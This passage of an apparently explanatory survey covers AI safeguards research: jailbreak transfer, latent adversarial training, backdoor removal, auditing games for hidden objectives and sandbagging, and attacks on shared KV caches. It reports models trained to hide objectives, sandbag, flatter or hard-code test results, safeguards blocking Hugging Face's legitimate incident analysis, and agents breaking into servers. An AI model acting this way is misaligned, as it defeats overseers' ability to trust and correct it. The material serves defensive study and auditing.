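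| Filtered and rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |

Rescaling required almost no resources and removed the gap on questions the model had practised, but not all of the gap on new ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model to slow its learning also made it look as resistant as the filtered one. The researchers conclude in their introduction that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is simply an artifact of how the weights were scaled. Their results don't fully support this, because they ran three repetitions of 293 steps rather than 10,000, and compared a filtered model rescaled to learn faster with an unfiltered model without that change.

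Their mathematical argument supports a more limited conclusion, that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow relearning. For example, a model that multiplies every input by zero contains no information about the right answer. If the right answer is the input itself, a single training step can correct the model by changing the zero to one. A guarantee would also have to limit how fast the attacker can learn.

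*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports mixed results from removing medical knowledge from models with up to 1.8 billion weights by filtering their training data. At the largest size, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge after token filtering as after a leading method for making a trained model forget. Filtering whole documents raised the amount of text needed to only 1.5 times that of the forgetting method. Larger models also needed less retraining relative to their original training to recover the knowledge, which suggests that filtering may protect the biggest models less well.

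*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Retraining restored the abilities that filtering had removed, and a retrained model with 3 billion weights performed almost the same as an unfiltered one. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted subject from the start. The combination worked better than suppression alone, but the tests covered only medical knowledge and models with up to about 1 billion weights.

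Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or for habits such as using toxic language. They also cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. Hacking skills are even harder to filter out, because defenders need the same knowledge as attackers.

### From open models to closed ones

Attackers can use an open language model as a surrogate for a closed one, as they do with image classifiers. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the gradients of open models to find strings of text that stopped those models from refusing harmful requests. Some of the strings also worked on closed models from OpenAI and Google, but they rarely worked on Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers suspected that the strings transferred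 well to OpenAI's models because one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers. If they were right, distilling a closed model into an open one gives attackers a better surrogate.

Meade, Patel and Reddy tested such strings on 13 open models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024) and found that they transferred inconsistently. The 2023 success rates are also a poor guide to current closed services, because a string has to get past the provider's filters as well as the model, and the provider can block known strings. Even a high success rate wouldn't prove that access to the surrogate's internals had helped, since the random-number control in the Gemini experiments also transferred well to a newer model.

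Stealing a closed model's weights would remove this uncertainty. The thief could develop attacks on an exact copy, and those attacks would work on the live model unless a filter caught them or the company had changed the model. The thief could also retrain the copy or remove its refusals, and the company could not monitor the copy's use or switch it off. Monitors that read a model's activations are also weaker against someone who has the weights, because that person can search privately for inputs the monitors miss.

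Theft would be worse for the company than publication in that outside researchers would still be unable to examine the model, so only the thief would learn its weaknesses. But far fewer people would have a copy, at least until the thief shared it. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run and retrain, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the most capable open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

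### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. They acknowledged that these models carry risks but argued that openness lets people find and fix vulnerabilities, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Anthropic did not sign, and a few days later its head, Dario Amodei, replied that open models were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

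An intrusion at Hugging Face supports the companies' point about defenders. After OpenAI agents broke into its servers, Hugging Face wanted to use advanced closed models to analyse what had happened. According to CBS News, the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus and Fable misclassified this work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead. But a provider could also make its closed models usable for such investigations by loosening restrictions for trusted customers.

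Research on defences supports the claim that openness helps people find flaws. O'Brien and colleagues published their models, so Rosati and colleagues could test them and find a weakness in the original comparison. Hossain and colleagues likewise tested defended models that other researchers had released. As with the image classifiers, access to the models let researchers show that claims of robustness were exaggerated.

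Critics reply that people can strip the safeguards from an open model and that nobody can recall the copies. When Anthropic found customers using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned their accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The developer of an open model would probably never have seen the requests. Finding a flaw also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's open model Kimi 2.6 to produce instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard reported this to Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News published its story.

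Whether a fix helps depends on who benefits from the flaw. A business whose e-mail agent is vulnerable to prompt injection will want the corrected version, though Tse and colleagues warn that not every business will install it, but someone who wants help with a weapon will keep the old copy. The letter's argument is therefore stronger for flaws that harm a model's users than for flaws in the safeguards meant to restrain users. The main chance to reduce the risk from flawed safeguards comes before release.

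Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open models use stricter risk limits than developers of closed ones, since they will have fewer ways to intervene later. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing a model in stages, so that its developer can watch for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. They also want developers to test how dangerous a model becomes after retraining. They knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

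## Developers and auditors who attack from the inside

Before release, a developer can see everything inside its model and can still change the weights. It can use that access to train the model against simulated attacks, and let independent auditors look inside the model for faults that the training missed. Both practices assume that someone with inside access will find more faults than someone without it. So far, the evidence for this is stronger in training than in auditing.

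### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training aims to correct weaknesses like the one in the four-number model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal for an image classifier as

min_θ E_{(x,y)∼D} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

As before, x is a picture, y its correct label, L the loss and θ the weights. D is the distribution of pictures and labels, and E is the average over D. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, chosen from S, the set of allowed changes. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the δ that makes the loss highest for each picture. The outer part is the training, which searches for weights that keep the average loss low under this attack.

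In practice, the developer alternates between the two parts, attacking the current model with projected gradient descent and then updating the weights as if the altered pictures were ordinary training examples. Mądry and colleagues used seven attack steps for each update on CIFAR-10, so training took roughly eight times as many gradient calculations as usual.

Nobody can be sure of finding the true maximum loss for a deep network, so this method has no proof like the one for randomised smoothing. However, 100,000 runs from random starting points around the same picture ended with similar losses, which suggests that the attack came close. Networks trained against a weaker attack, which changed each picture in one large step, learned to handle those particular changes but had no robustness against attacks with many steps. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every picture the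 same label.

The large CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. A seven-step attack lowered its accuracy to 50.0% when the attacker had the weights, and to 64.2% when the attacker used a separately trained copy. Keeping the weights secret would therefore have preserved about 14 percentage points of accuracy against this attack, but an attacker without them could still lower accuracy by 23 points.

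### Changing activations instead of inputs

Adversarial training often protects only against attacks like the ones used in training, as KataGo's developers found when new versions of the ring attack beat their fixes. Developers also struggle to train against an attack that nobody has discovered. One example is a trojan, or backdoor, which someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger.

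Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let the simulated attacker change the model's activations instead of its input. Let f be the part of the model that turns an input into activations at some chosen layer, and g the part that turns those activations into an answer. The goal is then

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖≤ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ),

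where i numbers the training examples and ε limits the size of the change δᵢ. Someone who can only send inputs can't make such changes, and Casper and colleagues were not trying to defend against someone who can. They hoped that training against an unrealistically strong attacker would also protect the model against realistic attacks that nobody had thought of.

A small example shows how this could work. Suppose a model accepts an input when

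score = 2 − 10h

is above zero. The activation h is 1 if the input contains a secret eight-letter password and 0 otherwise, so the password lowers the score to −8. There are about 209 billion possible passwords, and a near miss leaves h at 0, so gradients with respect to the input give no clue. An attacker who can change h directly sees the weakness immediately, because raising h by 0.1 lowers the score by 1. Training against that attacker reduces the 10. Once it is below 2, the password no longer works, although nobody has discovered what it was.

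The limit ε matters a great deal. If it let the attacker raise h by only 0.5, the model would withstand the simulated attack once the 10 had fallen just below 4. But the real password raises h by 1, so it would still lower the score to almost −2.

The same reasoning applies to larger models. A model that withstands every change up to a certain size in one layer's activations will also withstand any input change that alters those activations by no more than that amount. However, many combinations of activations can't arise from any input, and withstanding those too may reduce the model's ordinary accuracy. The approach is particularly convenient for language models because their activations, unlike words, can be changed by small amounts.

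Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in an image classifier, then trained it further on clean pictures while making adversarial changes to the pictures (ordinary adversarial training), adversarial changes to the activations (latent adversarial training), or random changes to the activations. Latent adversarial training produced all the best combinations of accuracy on unaltered pictures and accuracy under attack. On a score that combines the two, it improved the classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack not used in training and for trojans triggered by a small patch. For trojans triggered by natural features of a picture, the difference was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training often made the classifier more vulnerable to the 18 new attacks.

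The difference was also only about 1% for a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text. On the language model Llama 2, latent training removed the same trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one set of conversations and worse with another. Latent training, ordinary adversarial training and random changes all sometimes made a trojan harder to remove.

These attackers could alter activations, while those used to train the simulated runner HalfCheetah could only read them. The HalfCheetah attackers were no better as training partners than attackers without access. This difference in access may partly explain the different results, though the tasks also had little in common.

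### Training against a particular harmful answer

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the simulated attacker a more specific aim. For each harmful request x, they had a refusal y and a harmful answer ỹ. The attacker looks for the change that minimises

L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ),

which makes the harmful answer as likely as possible. The developer then adjusts the weights so that the model still prefers the refusal. The attacker may change activations at four layers, but only while the model is reading the request.

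The table shows results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. The first six rows give attack success rates, and the last gives the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with simulated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Requests reworded by another AI model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
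| Gradient search for a string (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient search for a string (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |

The simulated attacks improved robustness but lowered the MMLU score by about 2.6 points. The attack success rates may be too high, because the researchers estimate that in some cases most of the answers their automated judge counted as harmful were harmless. The researchers could still get around the defence by hand, for instance by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

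The last column doesn't show how much the deeper activations contributed, because the simulated attacker could also change the numbers that represent each token at the model's input. On Llama 2, training against changes to these input numbers alone kept every attack's success rate below 5%. Adding changes at deeper layers lowered the average further, but by less than 5 percentage points.

The reduction in computation was much larger. R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real attack strings throughout training, used more than 6,500 times as much computation as plain refusal training. The new method used nine times as much as plain refusal training and did at least as well as R2D2 on all but one measure.

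Sheshadri and colleagues also removed backdoors without knowing their triggers. They used five models that gave harmful answers whenever a prompt contained a secret keyword, and scored the answers automatically, giving safer ones higher scores. One model scored −10.1 when the keyword was present. Ordinary training on preferred answers raised this to −4.3, and adding latent attacks raised it to 2.5, compared with about 4 when the keyword was absent. On another model, latent attacks raised the score only to zero. Unlike in the earlier trojan experiments, the attacker aimed for roughly the kind of answer the backdoor produced, which probably helped.

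Latent training gave less protection against people who can retrain a model. The researchers made models forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then retrained them up to 20 times on the same two examples. The retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model's test scores when existing methods of forgetting were used, and 59.9% when latent attacks were added to those methods. Latent training therefore doesn't stop people who have a model's weights from recovering much of the knowledge it was made to forget.

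Both teams found that the results depended heavily on which layer they changed and by how much, and neither used a language model with more than 10 billion weights. Later researchers have tried to make the method more efficient and less damaging. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) notes that latent adversarial training takes more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. It reports similar robustness from a thousandth as many examples by training on personality traits instead of harmful requests. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) proposes a less demanding alternative to updating all the weights. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains for only 20 steps, with random changes to vulnerable layers, and then blends the result with the original model to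 preserve its abilities.

### The case for showing auditors the internals

Developers can't train against faults they never think to simulate, and they may have reasons to play down the ones they find. Independent auditors could help with both problems, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators had only black-box access in December 2025.

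*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send a model inputs and see its outputs. Such black-box tests can reveal faults but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every input. If a fault appears in one request out of 1,000, an auditor who sends 3,000 random requests will still miss it about 5% of the time, and will almost certainly miss a fault triggered only by an eight-letter password. Black-box auditors also can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without correcting the underlying fault.

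An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for failures, alter activations, and briefly retrain the model to see whether it can still do harmful things it refuses to do. Casper and colleagues also expect auditors to learn from what a model represents. Without white-box access, an auditor checking whether a model adjusts its answers to suit a user's politics can only compare its answers to conservative and liberal users in the cases tested. If nobody could tell from the activations which kind of user the model was answering, that would be stronger evidence that it treats them alike. Finding the user's politics in the activations wouldn't prove bias, though, since a model might represent them without acting on them.

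The researchers also want auditors to see training data, code, documentation and the results of internal tests. This information can help auditors choose better tests and trace a fault to its cause, even if they never see the weights.

Google argued against direct access to source code in 2021, telling the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues more moderately that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because querying a system shows how it really behaves, works for any kind of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, which depends partly on how much more they would find with it.

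### Looking for planted faults

Researchers can measure this with an auditing game, in which one group plants a fault in a model and another tries to identify it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored, and trained it to conceal that objective. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four human auditing teams found it.

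Auditors can therefore uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. The game is weaker evidence about the value of seeing the weights, because training data mattered too. Four teams are too few to separate the effects of the weights, the data and the auditors' skill, and the same teams couldn't play again because they would already know the answer.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had only one team of auditors, who examined ten models for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests of ability. Black-box access was not enough for them to identify the sandbagging models. Several methods that use a model's internals looked promising later, but by then the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the auditors would have succeeded with those methods during the game.

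Sheshadri and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using an AI agent as the auditor, since it can start afresh as often as needed. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden habits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each version its habit through either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used a weaker or stronger form of adversarial training to stop it from confessing. Covering every combination produced 56 models.

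The auditor ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with a model and usually had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any described the hidden habit. The researchers repeated each test 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
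| Letting the model write the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without the helper model | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their habit from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned it from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Across all 56 models, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

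These results depend on how well the researchers developed each tool as well as on the access it used, so they don't show that internals are useless to an auditor. The three best black-box tools had a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts for them, and without it they did no better than chat alone. Three of the white-box tools, by contrast, read activations from only 50 generic prompts.

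The auditor also made poor use of some evidence. Steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads. In another case, a model had a hidden habit of cheating on coding problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A tool correctly showed that the model was representing the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the habit.

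Reading activations helped much more with a model that was subtly hostile to AI regulation. Ordinary chat revealed the hostility in one of 16 attempts. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can interpret, raised the number to eight. An activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised it to 14. But two of the black-box tools succeeded 15 times.

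Even the black-box tools allowed things that a chat window normally doesn't, such as writing the start of a model's answer or having the model write the user's next message. Auditors may therefore need a developer's help even if they never look at activations or weights.

The study also shows that adversarial training can make a model harder to audit. The tools' average success rate fell from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Training that helps a model resist questions from attackers could also help it resist questions from auditors.

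All these habits came from narrow additional training, which can leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations. Faults that arose gradually might be harder to detect with white-box tools. But a more capable auditor might make better use of these tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve.

### Giving access without losing the model

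Developers worry that auditors could leak trade secrets or the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run their methods on the developer's servers without being able to copy the weights. The service would still have to limit what it returns. For example, an auditor who could see a language model's final activations and all its output scores could work out the exact weights of its last layer after enough different prompts. Carlini and colleagues, who did not have the activations, could recover that layer only up to an unknown linear transformation.

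In another arrangement, auditors would write their tests using a mock model, and the developer would run them on the real one. Auditors who need unrestricted access could work at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules would add legal protection, as they do in financial auditing. The researchers also suggest that employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

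Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of audit. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditors do | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for weeks or a few months, relying heavily on what the company tells them | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Gather direct evidence for months and check the company's own tests | About $1 million or more |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years with white-box access | Several million dollars a year |
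| 4 | Also check hardware and tamper-evident records for deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for all developers of leading models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't consider the two higher levels feasible yet, so their immediate recommendations don't include full white-box access to a company's activities. Auditors at the lower levels may still need weights or activations to check particular claims.

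Proposed safeguards for sensitive material include company-issued devices, supervised work at the company's offices, and dividing the audit so that no auditor sees everything. The proposals would also stop the company from watching or influencing the tests, because it could otherwise train its model to pass them. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would treat the refusal as evidence against it. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems not in public use.

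A trial at OpenAI in July and August 2026 used some of these safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, each sent a researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and had deep access to its internal monitoring. They found gaps in the monitoring, and OpenAI has since patched its live safeguards and widened the monitoring's coverage, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report and could remove sensitive information from the broad summary released to the public. The testers had not verified the repairs, so outsiders must still rely on OpenAI's claim that they work.

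## Language-model agents that hand each other their working memory

Language-model agents can send each other the numbers they computed while reading, instead of a written message. This shares their memory of a task but not the rule by which they make decisions. It saves time and sometimes improves their answers. But anyone who obtains the numbers may be able to work out what the sender has read, and a sender can use them to change the receiver's internal state directly.

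### What the KV cache stores

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To interpret the newest token t, the layer compares its query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and gives each token i the weight

w_i = exp(q_t·k_i/√d) / Σ_j exp(q_t·k_j/√d),

where d is the length of a key. The layer then averages the values using these weights. Suppose there are two tokens, whose scores q·k/√d are 2 and 0. Their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. If their values are 10 and 5, the result is about 9.4. The keys determine where the model looks, and the values determine what it finds there.

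The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change when the text gets longer, so the model can store them in a KV cache and do new calculations only for new tokens. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole text for every token it writes.

### Why agents pass it on

An agent that receives a text message has to process all of it, including any quotes from a document that another agent has already processed. The sender also has to write the message one token at a time, and may leave out something useful.

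*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which avoids both steps. In one version, four copies of a model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text. Instead of choosing a token at each step, the other three feed the activations of their last layer back in as the next input, for up to 80 steps. Each then passes its cache to the next agent, which puts it in front of its own and continues from there.

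Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than agents that exchanged text, and ran about four times as fast. It was usually more accurate too, though the text-based agents scored slightly higher in at least one test. The drawback is the size of the cache. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) measured an average of 279 megabytes per question in a similar system.

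LatentMAS can pass caches on unchanged because its agents all run the same model. A different model would compute different keys and values for the same text. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) therefore transforms one model's cache and fuses it with another's, and reports better results and efficiency than when the models exchange text.

Other systems replace the receiver's cache entirely, using a learned mapper. To build one, developers run the same texts through both models and fit a formula that predicts the receiver's keys and values from the sender's. The simplest kind looks for a table of numbers M that minimises

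Σ ‖k_receiver − M·k_sender‖² + λ‖M‖²,

and does the same for the values. The second term keeps the numbers in M small. Baser, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-in-the-Middle*, report that a mapper of this kind from NVIDIA preserved 73% to 98% of the receiving model's accuracy and made processing the prompt 2.7 to 25 times faster. Nothing in the formula rewards the mapper for preserving the receiver's safety training.

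### Reading private inputs from a cache

An agent given a customer's medical history may never mention it, but its cache still contains keys and values computed from that history. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an observer could recover by training a separate decoder network to reconstruct agents' private inputs from the caches they shared. A language model then judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original input.

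Their defence, also called LCGuard, alters the cache before an agent sends it. They trained it against the decoder. Let L_rec be the decoder's reconstruction loss, which is low when it recovers the private input, and L_task the loss on the agents' actual task. With φ for the weights of the defence and ψ for those of the decoder, the training looks for

min_φ max_ψ [L_task − β · Σ L_rec],

where β sets how much privacy counts compared with the task. The decoder tries to lower L_rec, while the defence tries to raise it without harming the task. (The main formula in the paper has a plus sign before β, which would reward the defence for making private inputs easier to recover. The step-by-step training procedure has the correct sign.)

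The table shows results on PrivacyLens, a privacy benchmark, for four agents in sequence running a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model.

| Protection | Attack success rate | Task score | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.871 | 0.720 | 0.780 |
| Training agents to keep private information out of their answers | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Adding random noise to the caches | 0.332 | 0.420 | 0.285 |
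| LCGuard, trained separately for each agent | 0.259 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| LCGuard, trained for the whole system | 0.216 | 0.710 | 0.710 |

LCGuard cut the attack success rate by about three quarters and hardly changed the task score, although helpfulness fell by 9%. Training agents to be discreet barely helped, because it changed what they wrote but not their caches. Training LCGuard for the whole system worked better than protecting each agent separately, perhaps because an observer can combine traces of the same information from several caches.

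The figure of 0.216 is uncertain, because Asif and colleagues report 0.270 for what they label as the same setting in a separate test of different values of β. Results also depend on the attacker. With a lower β, the success rate rose from 0.285 for a small decoder to 0.365 for the largest one they tried. As with the image classifiers, a better attack might succeed where these failed.

A simpler attack may need no trained decoder. In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position, so anyone with the model's weights can work out which token produced them. Baser and colleagues tried this on 500 invented private records, such as medical forms, after a mapper had translated the records' caches. With the default mapper for Qwen3, they recovered 94.6% of the tokens and all ten private details in each record. Leaving out the first layer didn't keep the text private,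 because trained probes recovered 51% to 86% of the tokens from deeper layers.

This attack could be a problem for LCGuard, which, according to its implementation details, alters only the keys and values of the final layer. If agents also share the earlier layers, as in LatentMAS, an observer who has the public model could ignore the protected layer and read the first one.

### Answering from a cache that another model computed

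A shared cache also affects the agent that receives it. Suppose a coding assistant has been trained to ignore instructions planted in web pages. It sends a cheaper subagent to read a page. The subagent returns its cache through a mapper, and the assistant answers without itself processing the page.

Baser and colleagues tested this arrangement with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained to resist prompt injection. The attacker, who knew nothing about the models or the mapper, planted instructions to output a particular word. An attack succeeded if the answer began with that word.

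| Model that read the text | Model that answered | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened model | Hardened model | 0.4% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 | Ordinary Llama 3.1 | 34.7% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.1 | Hardened model, no mapper | 31.9% |
| Smaller Llama 3.2 | Hardened model, four default mappers | 26.2% to 29.7% |
| Smaller Llama 3.2 | Hardened model, another mapper | 44.2% |
| Smaller Llama 3.2 | Smaller Llama 3.2 | 42.7% |

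The third row explains most of the failure. Ordinary Llama 3.1 has the same architecture as the hardened model, so the hardened model could use its cache directly, without translation error. Almost all the protection still disappeared. Training against prompt injection had mainly changed how the hardened model represents untrusted text as it reads, but here ordinary Llama 3.1 had done the reading. A more accurate mapper would therefore probably not restore the defence.

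Refusals of harmful requests can fail for a similar reason. Arditi and colleagues found that refusal depends on particular patterns in a model's activations. A model that receives another model's cache doesn't form those patterns from the request in the usual way. Baser and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and mappers. With an ordinary sender, the handoff significantly increased harmful answers in 13 combinations, by up to 24.6 percentage points, though harmful answers became less common in five others. When the researchers replaced the sender with a public copy whose refusals had been removed, harmful answers rose in all 24 combinations, by 16.3 to 45.4 points. The receiver kept much of its general ability, so ordinary capability tests might not reveal the problem.

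None of these attacks required access to the receiver's weights, but white-box access to the whole path from sender through mapper to receiver could make an attacker much stronger. An attack using gradients through the whole path succeeded 92.5% of the time on one Llama model, compared with 37.5% for a standard gradient attack on the receiver alone. Across the 24 combinations, attacking the whole path was significantly better in 11 and never significantly worse.

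The mapper can also carry a backdoor. The researchers added examples to the data used to fit one mapper so that a trigger phrase raised the rate of harmful answers from 20.8% to as much as 49.2%. Without the phrase, the altered mapper produced fewer harmful answers than the clean one, so an auditor who didn't know the phrase would have preferred the altered mapper.

### A guard that depends on secrecy

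Baser and colleagues propose HandoffGuard, a small network that corrects the translated cache before the receiver uses it. They trained it to make the receiver begin its reply as it would have after reading the prompt directly. They trained it with both the ordinary sender and a copy of that sender that does not refuse requests.

Against that altered sender, the guard brought the receiver's rate of harmful answers to within 4.5 percentage points of normal for all three pairs of models, with little effect on the receiver's abilities. A stronger version reduced harmful answers further but refused too many harmless requests, including 87.4% of those phrased as role-play on Llama.

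The guard was less satisfactory against prompt injection. The standard version lowered the success rate from 29.6% to 10.0% and the stronger one to zero, but both did so by making the model refuse. The stronger version refused 94% of inputs that contained planted instructions and 18% of those that didn't, so an attacker could still stop the agent from doing its job, even without being able to make it print the chosen word.

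The most effective attack on the guard was to retrain the sender through it, which requires the guard's weights and which the researchers describe as costly. After 300 training steps, the receiver answered 73.3% to 87.5% of harmful requests, depending on the pair of models. The researchers also report the same retraining without the guard for two pairs. Its success rates against the guarded system were 12.1% and 9.2%, below the rates at which the receivers normally answer such requests.

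Keeping the guard's weights secret gives substantial protection in this case, but it isn't the kind of secrecy Kerckhoffs recommended, because the weights are part of the design. They would be easier to replace than a whole language model's, since the guard for the Ministral pair has only about 10 million and trains in 1,000 steps. Replacing them after a leak would help only if attacks on the old guard failed against the new one, which hasn't been tested.

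### False and altered caches

Someone who controls a sender, or a server between two agents, can also change the cache directly. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* (2026) studies such changes in LatentMAS. According to Beheshti and Xu's summary of its results in *KVMARK* (2026), an attacker can work out a harmful change from a few examples, and the change keeps 92% of its effect on new ones. A filter that reads messages can't catch the change because the agents exchange no text at that point.

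Brito and Baquero examined a system in which several specialists hold different pieces of evidence, and each sends a coordinator a short written statement along with its cache. They compromised one specialist per question and compared this system with one that used only text. The table gives the share of 65 questions the coordinator answered correctly.

| Compromised specialist | With caches | With text only |
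|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3% | 23.1% |
| Argues for a wrong answer | 23.1% | 32.3% |
| Random numbers in part of its cache | 0% | 29.2% |
| Part of its cache multiplied by eight | 0% | 30.8% |

The last two attacks can't be used on the text system, so the researchers attacked its written statements in comparable ways. It scored higher under attack than it normally does, so a difference of a few questions means little here. The collapse to zero is much too large to be chance variation, and it also occurred with the same model on 7,405 questions from another benchmark.

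A filter that looked for unusually large numbers caught both crude attacks every time. It caught none of the attacks that used gradients to find harmful changes of normal size, and these reduced accuracy to 7.7%. When the attacker had to reuse changes computed for other questions, accuracy was 24.6% with one method and 35.4% with another. White-box access to the coordinator therefore made this attack much more damaging.

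### What an integrity check can establish

A message authentication code is a more reliable way to detect tampering in transit. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the cache, its own identity, the session and its written statement. The receiver repeats the calculation. If anyone has changed the cache, the codes won't match, and nobody can make a valid new code without the key. Kerckhoffs's principle applies well here because the method is public and the operator can replace the key.

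Brito and Baquero's implementation accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The researchers hadn't saved the caches' full contents, so they got these totals by replaying recorded descriptions of them. In smaller tests on real cache data, the implementation also caught every change. When the coordinator ignored a rejected cache and used the others, it answered 33.8% of the questions correctly, about the same share as without an attack.

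The code proves only that the cache hasn't changed since someone with the key signed it. A compromised specialist can therefore sign a harmful cache, and the receiver will accept it.

Beheshti and Xu try to cover more cases by hiding a watermark in the cache itself. To each of certain numbers x, the sender adds αs, where α is small and s is either +1 or −1, as determined by a secret key. The checker multiplies the result by s:

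(x + αs)s = xs + α.

Because the signs are random, the terms xs nearly cancel when averaged over many numbers, and α remains. With the wrong key, the watermark cancels too. The checker turns the average into a score and accepts a cache that scores above 0.01. In 1,500 handoffs, scores were at least 0.291 with the correct key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. The watermark had no clear effect on the accuracy of the agents' answers.

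The researchers call the watermark fragile, meaning that a harmful change should destroy it, and report 100% detection under attack. But "detection" here means that the checker still found the watermark, so by the stated rule it would have accepted the altered caches. One attack cut the agents' accuracy from 92.4% to 1.4%, while the average score fell only from 0.307 to 0.302. Even raising the threshold to 0.291, the lowest score recorded without an attack, would not reliably catch this attack. The score barely changes because adding c to a number in the cache adds cs to the checker's calculation, and these terms cancel just as the original contents do.

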